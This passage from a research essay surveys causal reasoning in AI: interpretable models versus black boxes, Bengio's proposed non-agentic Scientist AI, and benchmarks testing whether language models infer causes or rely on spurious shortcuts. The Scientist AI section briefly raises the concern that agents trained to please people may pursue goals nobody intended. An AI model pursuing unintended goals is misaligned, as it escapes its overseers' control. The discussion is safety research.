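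Many explanations of black-box models are simpler models that imitate them. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant assessed by the original cannot tell which group his case is in. Even when the two models agree, they may reach the same answer in different ways. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to its scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Outsiders could not check, because the company kept the formula secret. She contrasts COMPAS with a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts reoffending about as well.

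Rudin thinks black boxes often lack the accuracy advantage usually claimed for them when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. With such data, many different models perform about equally well, and at least one is likely to be readable. She adds that if a black box has found an important pattern, a readable model can probably use it too. For images, she points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples. This helps little with generalist models, because nobody has a readable model that can translate, write code and discuss a contract. Her argument can still be a reason not to use a generalist model for a decision, such as setting bail, for which a readable model exists.

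Researchers who use activation patching could say that Rudin's criticism does not apply to them, since they intervene on the network itself instead of building an imitation. But Rudin writes that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. This is true of the small network for hierarchical equality, because anyone who has recovered its algorithm can run that instead. For large models, researchers have recovered partial descriptions of how these models handle particular prompts. By Rudin's standard, these descriptions are useful for science but not yet enough for a sentencing decision.

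### An AI that explains but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building a system around explanation for the sake of safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that AI agents trained to imitate or please people may come to pursue goals nobody intended. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by inference from those theories.

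Instead of committing to its favourite theory, the system would weigh the answers of all of them:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $T$ is a theory, $x$ is the situation and $y$ is the outcome. Suppose one theory has probability 0.7 and implies a 1% chance that a new chemical process will cause an explosion, while a rival theory has probability 0.3 and implies a 50% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 16%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have estimated 1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using these combined estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated chance of serious harm is above a set limit.

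The system would also treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, not as a fact. If a web page claims that a supplement cures insomnia, one theory might be that the supplement works and another that the author sells it. A causal parrot would just repeat the claim.

Thomas argues that Bayesian updating only redistributes belief among hypotheses that someone has already specified, and cannot create a new one. How far this criticism applies to the Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues depends on how inventive its theory-generating part is. Since a Scientist AI would not act, it would also need people to run the experiments that distinguish causes from correlations.

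A more worrying objection is that anyone could turn a system built around explanation into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and they call for regulation as well because they do not think technical design alone can prevent it. They also consider that a prediction might cause the outcome it describes, as when a forecast of a bank's collapse starts a run on the bank. Their remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if its answer had no influence.

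It is less clear how much of the system a person could check. There are far too many possible theories to add up one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the sum. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. Someone could read the main theories behind the 16% estimate and find them sensible, but would still have to trust a neural network for the number.

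## Can models work out causes they have not memorised?

Developers would have less reason to build causal machinery into a system if ordinary language models could already work out causes for themselves. Testing whether they can requires questions about causes that no training text describes. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well at identifying which of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other, but plenty of textbooks contain the answers, so the model may have memorised them.

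The simplest way to test whether a model can work out causes it has not memorised is to replace the variables with letters or made-up words, so the model has nothing to recall about them. Researchers can also state a causal graph, which may contradict common knowledge, and ask what follows from it. Or they can generate new data or a new program for every question. The most demanding tests hide a simulated system behind a text interface and let the model run experiments on it.

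A model can still use *methods* it has read about, such as the adjustment formula. That is not a problem, because the causal parrot hypothesis is about remembered facts.

### Puzzles with nothing to recall

Zhijing Jin and colleagues published two early benchmarks of this kind, CLadder and Corr2Cause, in 2023. CLadder contains about 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question describes a small causal graph and gives some probabilities, and the model needs a calculation like the one for the hospital's treatment to answer yes or no. In Corr2Cause, the model instead gets a list of correlations and has to judge whether a causal claim follows from them.

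Suppose a model is given a Corr2Cause-type problem about a closed system of three variables, meaning that there are no hidden variables. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the model must decide whether A directly causes C. Since A is independent of B, its correlation with C cannot come through B, so a causal arrow must join A and C. By the same argument, another must join B and C. If C caused both A and B, or sat in the middle of a causal chain between them, A and B would be correlated. Both arrows must therefore point at C, so A does directly cause C, as long as no effects cancel out exactly.

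Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on Corr2Cause, and the models did little better than chance. Training on the task raised the scores, but they dropped again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

This is still hard for later models. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba that can reason at length before answering, scored 34.5 out of 100 on Corr2Cause and 82.3 on CLadder. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because researchers usually score Corr2Cause by how well a model picks out the minority of claims that follow. Still, the gap suggests that using a causal graph is easier for such a model than finding one. The CLadder score may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, since Dai and colleagues found faults, such as missing information, in 8 of the 50 questions they sampled.

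Accuracy also depends on how a question is presented. Dai and colleagues wrote their own questions in symbols, computer code and everyday English, using the same kinds of causal structure in each. Qwen3-8B, a smaller related model, got 35.4% right in symbols, 19.8% in English and 16.1% in code. Its score fell by roughly half when the questions were not in symbols, which suggests that it had not fully separated the causal problem from its presentation.

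### Explaining away

In statistics, a collider is a graph in which two causes point to one effect. It makes a good test because association and causal reasoning give opposite answers.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone burns toast or takes a steamy shower, and each happens half the time, independently. Three of the four equally likely combinations set off the alarm, and two of those three involve burnt toast, so someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of burnt toast at 2/3. If they then learn that the shower was steamy, the chance falls back to 1/2, because the shower already accounts for the alarm. This drop is called explaining away. A reasoner that only associates things that go together would instead think burnt toast more likely.

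In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave questions of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, and compared the answers with those of 48 people from an earlier experiment. One item describes a world in which high urbanisation and low interest in religion both cause high socio-economic mobility. Given that mobility and urbanisation are both low, the respondent rates how likely low interest in religion is, from 0 to 100. Other versions reversed the direction of some variables, so that high urbanisation caused low mobility, for example, which meant that remembered sociology could not have helped with every version.

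GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the human participants. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro got the direction wrong. People also tended to think that one cause made the other more likely when they knew nothing about the effect, although the causes were supposed to be independent. Claude made this mistake least.

Some of the four language models tested, all now old, were less prone than people to a well-known error on causal stories they had not memorised. But the models' answers varied more than people's did between economics, sociology and weather, which Dettki and colleagues take as a sign that the models relied more on knowledge of the subject. The questions also did not specify how strong each cause was, so they test whether a judgement moves in the right direction more than whether the number is right.

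### Reading causes from data

The collider study gave models the causal graph, but analysts more often start with a table of data and have to decide what to adjust for. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this with CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows, built around traps such as Simpson's paradox. The easiest questions name the confounder and ask the model to adjust for it, while the hardest ask only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

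One of their side experiments shows how names can override data. They simulated the health effects of a drink and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The name had no effect on health, and the data showed a benefit in two of the four cases and harm in the other two. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the drink beneficial every time. All three models were therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

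In the main benchmark, the models answered either from the raw table or after writing and running a program to analyse it. Using code helped most of the stronger models. GPT-4.1's score rose from 25.2% to 37.3% of the available marks, and that of o4-mini, the best model with or without code, rose from 40.7% to 43.0%. On the hardest questions, o4-mini rose from 17.8% to 32.8%. Some small models did worse with code, and Mistral-7B fell from 14.4% to 7.7%. According to Du and colleagues, the models whose scores fell were ones whose code often failed to run, and one attempt at debugging could restore their original scores.

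Models without code thus failed partly because they could not do the calculations, and few statisticians could adjust 500 rows for a confounder by eye either. But o4-mini's score on counterfactual questions stayed below 20% with or without code. The marking scheme also gives credit for features such as stating uncertainty, so a low mark does not always mean a wrong conclusion. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample of 150 its marks differed from those of three statistics PhD students by an average of 11% of the maximum mark.

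### Training on invented causal systems

If models lack causal reasoning because their training text rarely requires it, developers could generate practice problems and train models on them. Testing those models on other tasks would be a good way to find out what they learned.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, built such problems from short computer programs with a hidden input. In one of them, the program takes a number $x$, draws a secret whole number $r$ from 2 to 8, and then applies these rules:

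- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is below 5, the result is $x + r$.
- If $x$ is above 15 and $r$ is 5 or more, the result is $r \times x$.
- If $x$ is 15 or less, the result is $r - x$.

Suppose a run with $x = 20$ gave 23, and we want to know what the same run would have given with $x = 10$. The second rule would have given at least 100, so the first rule applied and $r$ was 3. Inferring $r$ is called abduction. The next step, action, is to change $x$ to 10 while keeping $r$ at 3. The last step, prediction, is to calculate the new result, 3 − 10 = −7. If the question states that $r$ is 3, abduction is unnecessary and the question is about an intervention.

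Models had trouble with that first step. Accuracy for o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25–40% lower when they had to infer the hidden number than when the question supplied it. Some models tried every possible value, and others assumed one because the problem looked too complicated.

The researchers then trained small models on programs with simple if-else rules. One group learned to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, while the other was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers however the model reached them. The table shows the percentage of fully correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

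| Test programs | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else rules, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer if-else rules | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden numbers | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Training by imitation worked well on the familiar kind of program but added little once the structure changed. Reinforcement learning carried over better, including to word problems such as party budgets with an unknown fee, where imitation did not help at all. Loops remained very hard for both groups of models. Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini to grade the written reasoning. By its grading, the models trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the right three steps but made arithmetic mistakes, which is encouraging if the grading is accurate.

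In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on structural causal models that GPT-5 had written as programs, with four-letter nonsense words as variable names. The training systems grew from two variables to eight, and the test systems had up to ten. The model's share of correct answers rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new systems with nonsense names, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on systems with medical names, which it had never trained on. It also improved on systems described in plain English. GPT-5.5, a far more capable model without this training, scored 44.7% on the systems with nonsense names and 60.9% on the medical ones.

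These scores look low partly because the model earned credit only when it got every queried variable right. The result with nonsense names is better evidence about recall, since no training text could have mentioned those variables. GPT-5.5's better score on medical names might mean that familiar terms help, but the medical systems may also have been easier, since every untrained model in the comparison did better on them.

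Dai and colleagues did get imitation to transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B to copy larger models' correct answers to 66,603 questions of 18 types, written in symbols, code and English. Its average on seven outside benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 68.1%, and its Corr2Cause score rose from 32.3 to 47.7. Variety seems to have mattered, since in a smaller experiment, training on only one of the three forms added 20.4 points on that form but 7.6 on the others. Imitation may therefore have failed in the earlier study as much because of the narrow set of programs as because of imitation itself, though the two teams also used different models.

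These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a language model can only repeat causal facts, because the answers did not exist until someone ran the program. However, in nearly all of these problems the model is given the causal system and has to work out what follows from it, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could discover a system itself. They are also weak evidence about learning from prediction alone, because the training used answers that researchers had checked against known causal models.

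### What-if questions without a right answer

Real what-if questions rarely come with a program that can compute the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single correct answer, so GPT-5.4 graded the explanations instead. It turned each answer into a graph of claims and causal links and checked whether the answer supported each link. It also marked each answer separately against a list of requirements written for that question. The final score is the average of the two marks. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.62%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11%.

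I would not put much weight on those scores, low or high, as a measure of causal reasoning, for the reasons in the next paragraph.

The link check tests only whether the answer supports each link, not whether the link is true, so a consistent but false story could earn full marks. A link could also fail because GPT-5.4 misread the answer when drawing the graph. The winning model comes from the same company as the judge, and models sometimes give higher scores to writing like their own. The models may also have recalled some answers, because Wang and colleagues gathered their questions from public sites such as Quora and *xkcd What If*, where people had already discussed many of them.

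Video gives models less help than text does. Foss, Evans and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *CausalVQA* so that models could not answer them from the wording alone. The questions are about real-world footage, and include what would happen next and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The leading multimodal models of mid-2025 did substantially worse than people, especially when they had to anticipate events or judge a hypothetical action, though newer models may do better. Wrong answers may come from poor perception as well as poor reasoning. For example, a model that misjudges whether a cup will fall may not have seen how close it was to the edge.

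### Repairing a hidden system

Unlike all the tests discussed so far, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) required models, 12 in total, to choose their own evidence. The benchmark appeared in October 2026 and covers much newer models than the studies of colliders and data tables.

Each problem in its main part is a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward, whose output has dropped. The model reads a report listing about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, then has 15 experiments to find the cause. In each, it can record how 400 units currently run or set any of the controls on a fresh batch of 400. A hidden structural causal model determines the results, which the model being tested can analyse with Python. It then recommends a fix and gives a causal account of the fault.

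The names and units are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the causal roles at random, so a model cannot work out which control matters from what it knows about greenhouses. In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when the best setting is 25.6. This leads to a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because a hidden difference between planting groups affects all of them. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

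Each system has one of nine causal structures, and in each structure a different fix chosen from correlations alone would fail. The last column shows the share of systems that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, fixed.

| Structure | What makes it misleading | Fixed by Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal looks causal because it shares a cause with the outcome | 61 |
| Selection | The records leave out some units in a way that distorts the correlations | 56 |
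| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 83 |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 78 |
| Dose window | Too much of the right control is as bad as too little | 72 |
| Competing causes | Two independent faults each explain part of the loss | 6 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 |
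| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second fault | 6 |

To grade a fix, the benchmark runs it on the hidden model and compares the improvement with that of the best fix it could find:

$$B = \frac{J_{\text{fix}} - J_0}{J_{\text{best}} - J_0}$$

Here $J_{\text{fix}}$, $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_0$ are the expected values of the real outcome under the recommended fix, the best fix and no change. The model never observes this outcome. A fix that makes the outcome worse scores $B = 0$. A fix passes if $B$ is at least 0.9, so correcting only one of two faults is rarely enough. For example, if the best fix raised a yield from 690 to 1,040, the recommended fix would have to raise it to at least 1,005.

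The causal account gets a separate grade. The model has to name a signal that marks the hidden cause, list the signals that correlate with the outcome only through confounding, and say whether each control that acts on the cause helps or harms. To pass, it must average at least 0.8 across these three tasks. With one such control and two confounded signals, a model that missed one of the signals but got everything else right would score (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and pass. A model that named the wrong marker could score at most 0.67.

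Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass. Averaged over three runs on 54 test systems, they accepted 43% of answers from Astra, 32% from GPT-6.1 Sol (another OpenAI model) and 17% from Claude Opus 5.5. These averages are noisy, as Sol's individual runs scored 43%, 22% and 31%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%.

Counting only the fix, Astra repaired 53% of the systems and a simple script repaired 51%. The script ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose. The small gap is discouraging for anyone who wants to use Astra as a scientist, but it does not show that Astra relied on correlations, because the script also runs experiments, which separate real causes from false leads. The script also kept all its data, whereas the models saw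 only the latest result and their own notes unless they used code to look up earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history of its investigation, its fix rate rose from 50% in its first run to 65%.

Astra's repairs cannot have come from memory, because the roles were random. They were not luck either, because choosing controls and doses at random fixed only 8.3% of the full set of 540 systems. So Astra can find causes it has not memorised, at least in simulated systems with one main fault. It is much less clear whether it understands the systems it has repaired.

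The investigation records show that, in its first run, Astra tested a control that acts on the cause in 94% of systems and tested it in the helpful direction in 89%, but ran a working fix in only 50%. When it did not, it usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Most open-weight models tested a relevant control by itself in fewer than half of their attempts. Models that ran a working fix nearly always recommended it.

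Across all 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal account. In the first runs, the share was about four fifths for Astra but less than half for Opus 5.5. A model can evidently find a working setting by chance, without identifying why it works. The accounts describe the simulated system, so even a correct one does not show that the model's stated reasons led it to the fix.

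Every solver did badly on the two structures that need separate fixes for two faults. Astra solved each structure in one of 18 attempts (6%). In three of the hidden-subtype systems, Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the two groups of patients or plants but left out the fix for the other fault. The script never solved either structure.

Models did far better in a second part of the benchmark, where Chen and colleagues told them which variables to examine and they only had to collect and interpret the evidence. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the basic questions correctly in at least one setup. Models that had to guess without data got about half right. Replacing the variable names with symbols made almost no difference to the guesses, so the names did not reveal the answers. Answering a causal question and working out which question to ask seem to be fairly different skills.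 Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on this part and among the worst at repairs. The GPT-6 models, which led on repairs, peaked at 92–94% on the basic questions and did noticeably worse than the best Claude models on harder decisions.

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the failed repairs come from poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or poor search, because telling these apart would take further controlled experiments. They also warn that success in simulated systems does not show that a model is ready for real scientific or policy work.

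### The result that would settle it

A repair can come from trial and error, so a higher score on ACED would not settle whether a model can work out causes. Pearl said that a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trying actions, cannot infer what two of them will do together. His objection suggests a better test. After the 15 experiments, researchers could stop the model from running any more and ask it to predict the effects of combinations it had never tried, and what would have happened to particular units under different settings. These predictions would be easy to check because the hidden simulator can compute every answer.

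The causal structures would have to differ from any the model had practised on, and the variables would need meaningless names. The model should also beat a statistical program that has the same data but no causal model. If it did so reliably, including in systems with two faults, it would be very hard to maintain that such models only repeat or associate. If it kept failing even with full access to its data and the chance to run many experiments, while a program with an explicit causal model succeeded, the case for building in explicit causal machinery would be much stronger. To draw conclusions about prediction in particular, researchers would have to find the same success in a model trained only to predict text.

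## How spurious correlations shape model behaviour

The best models can sometimes work out causes they have not memorised, but they can still use a shortcut when it gives the right answer. Most training checks only whether the answer is right, and a shortcut is often easier to learn than the cause.

### Why training finds shortcuts

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using equal numbers of photos of each. In 95% of the photos the background fits the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A network that uses only the background gets 95% right in training. On a set of photos where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it gets 5% right.

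Colour is easier to detect than the shape of an animal, so the network will probably learn the background first. After that, it has much less reason to learn the shape. An untrained network that gives each animal a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it learns to give 0.95 to the animal that fits the background, the loss falls to

$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.20$$

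Each photo changes the parameters in proportion to the error in the network's probability. The average error was 0.5 at the start and is now 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The pressure to learn the shape is therefore less than a fifth of what it was. The network could still reduce its loss by learning the shape, but a large network could also do so by memorising the few cows on sand.

Sometimes the shortcut is the best predictor available. Suppose the background is right 95% of the time, but shape is right only 90% of the time because many of the photos are blurred, and the two cues err independently. When they disagree, the odds favour the background by 19 to 9, so it is right about 68% of the time. A perfect learner would follow the background, and more photos of the same kind would only confirm that choice. Leeb and colleagues trace many such correlations to how people collect data.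 For example, photographers find most of their cows in fields.

### How to test for a shortcut

A paired edit changes one factor in an input and leaves the rest alone. A researcher might paste the same cow onto sand and see whether the answer changes. If $x_i$ is an original input, $x_i'$ the edited one and $f$ the model's answer, the share of answers that change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq f(x_i')]$$

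where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The background should not matter here, so the ideal score is 0. A network that uses only the background scores 1. As Leeb and colleagues point out, edits like this are interventions, so they reveal which parts of the input cause the output. But if an edit accidentally changes two things, nobody can tell which one mattered.

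Worst-group accuracy does not require any editing. Researchers sort the test examples into groups by label and cue, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and report the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\min_g P(f(x) = y \mid g)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $g$ is the group. The background-only network gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, so its average accuracy is 95% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

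*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest that uses similar groups to test logic. The argument "all roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion but is invalid. The organisers sort arguments by whether they are valid and whether they are plausible. They then measure a *content effect*, which averages the accuracy gap between valid and invalid arguments and the gap between plausible and implausible ones, balancing each comparison for the other property. The final score is

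$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{content effect})}$$

so a model that judges arguments partly by whether it already believes them loses marks even if its accuracy is high.

Multimodal models can take a similar shortcut when they describe a picture. Forks usually appear next to plates, so a model might report a fork beside a plate when there is no fork on the table. A researcher could test this by erasing the fork from a photo and asking again. If the model still reports a fork, its answer comes from the surroundings. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) note that vision researchers have documented networks that rely on background colour, and they looked for an equivalent in text.

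### The form of a sentence

Grammar is one proposed source of spurious correlations. In one example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech.

Shaib and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by fine-tuning OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as facts about countries or genres, had its own sentence form. A fact about a country might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then tested the model on altered sentences, some in the usual form for that kind of fact and some in the form used for another kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the smallest and largest versions of the model, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters.

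| Change to the wording | 1B, usual form | 1B, borrowed form | 13B, usual form | 13B, borrowed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 42 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 93 | 42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 90 | 41 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 | 25 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 84 | 50 |

Borrowed sentence forms cut accuracy by about half, and the larger model did no better. When sentences kept their usual form, replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference, so the models were making little use of the sentences' meaning. But using random words with the same grammar sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the sequence of parts of speech was not the only cue.

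Shaib and colleagues deliberately made every sentence in their experiment vague, so that it stated only that two things were associated. If the data contained both a person's birthplace and her occupation, a model had to rely mainly on the form of the sentence to determine which one to give. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to associate a sentence form with a subject, but not that a model would follow the form when the wording makes the question clear.

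Shaib and colleagues then tested existing models on two public datasets. When they replaced words with synonyms in a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o scored 69% with "in-domain" sentence forms and 36% with "cross-domain" ones. GPT-4o mini scored 100% and 44%. However, they had classed a form as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it didn't. A model that has just answered a question wrongly will probably get a light rewording of it wrong too, whatever the reason, so a gap was almost certain to appear.

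The samples may also have been tiny. All of Llama 4 Maverick's scores on the tweets match multiples of one sixth or one ninth, as they would with six and nine prompts. Shaib and colleagues call their results on GPT-4o and Llama speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the datasets. They also found that sentence forms could change how often OLMo 2 refused harmful requests.

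### Order and belief in stories

People usually mention a cause before its effect, so a model can often find the cause in a story by picking the event mentioned first. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested this shortcut with about 2,500 generated stories, mostly using GPT-4o. Each story told a chain of causes either forwards or backwards. In one backwards story, a charity fundraiser succeeds because of a wine tasting, which was organised because of an art exhibition. The wording made each link explicit. Three graduate students who had not seen the chains recovered the right order in over 98% of 150 sampled stories.

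GPT-4o did very well on the forwards stories. On the backwards stories, it often named the event mentioned earlier as the cause, and its accuracy fell further as the chains grew longer.

A second set of stories contradicted common beliefs. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. According to the story, the job led to her happiness, but a model that relies on general knowledge will answer that it didn't. Yamin and colleagues also built stories from a database of causal claims found on the web, in which roughly 5% of the links contradicted the model's general knowledge. Some of these stories used the original sentences and others used newly generated ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

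| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences, no conflict with belief | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Generated sentences, conflict | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Original sentences, no conflict | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Original sentences, conflict | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model first wrote out all the causal links in the story as a graph, and a program then followed the graph to get the answer. This nearly closed the gap, so the model could evidently identify the links but failed to use them when it answered directly. In the backwards stories, the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model the story and its own graph and asked it to answer.

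Some of the gap may come from the distance between events rather than from belief. One surprising pair linked the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices. Such pairs are probably further apart in their chains than unsurprising pairs, which would make them harder for any reader. But distance cannot easily explain the results for stories told backwards, because those stories used the same kind of chain as the ones told forwards.

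### New numbers and irrelevant details

The best-known evidence that models take shortcuts in mathematics comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, accuracy on the original questions was towards the high end of the range for the new versions. They suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. They also concluded more broadly that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

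Irrelevant details can make models get school maths problems wrong. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Using every number is a good shortcut in school maths because nearly every number in a problem is needed. When irrelevant details were added, accuracy fell for every model tested, and by more than 65% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra detail helped some a lot and others only a little.

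Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined the first of these experiments. Fifty versions of one question are not fifty independent questions, since a hard question tends to stay hard when the names change. They therefore gave each question its own difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_q$$

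Here $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, $u_q$ is the difficulty of question $q$, and $\beta_1$ measures the effect of the rewriting. Only 8 of the 20 open models tested showed a statistically significant effect.

The rewriting had also made the numbers larger on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues added a term for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. The edits had made the arithmetic harder and the questions unfamiliar, so a lower score was not clear evidence that the models had memorised patterns.

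Other models seemed to fail for other reasons. Phi-2 no longer showed the effect when it could write code and have a computer do the arithmetic. When Gemma 2B had to begin its answers with a list of the given quantities, it improved enough that the effect disappeared. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns.

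The other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 original questions, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the test could miss a real drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant details, which are the stronger evidence of a shortcut because hard arithmetic can't explain the kiwi error. The kiwi result still stands for the models of 2024, but newer models are much better at maths and may not make the same error.

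### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model that relies on a shortcut can also pass every test of prediction and fail only on a new kind of question. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses, but they did not explain what kept the planets in orbit. Newton's law of gravitation did, and it also applied to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law.

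They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which follows

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted them, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

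Vafa and colleagues say that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The odd formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search program will fit some formula to any set of bad predictions. The inaccurate force predictions alone show that the network did not carry Newton's law over to the new task.

Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The networks' boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. This suggests that the networks had learned only as much about the board as their training task required.

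Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the models also had to infer what they were calculating.

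Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate the force.

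Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more robust. It still did not learn Newton's law, but fitted ellipses to the last 100 positions. It began to represent the force accurately only when they cut its input to two positions. Newton's law shows why two can be enough:

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\vec{r}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

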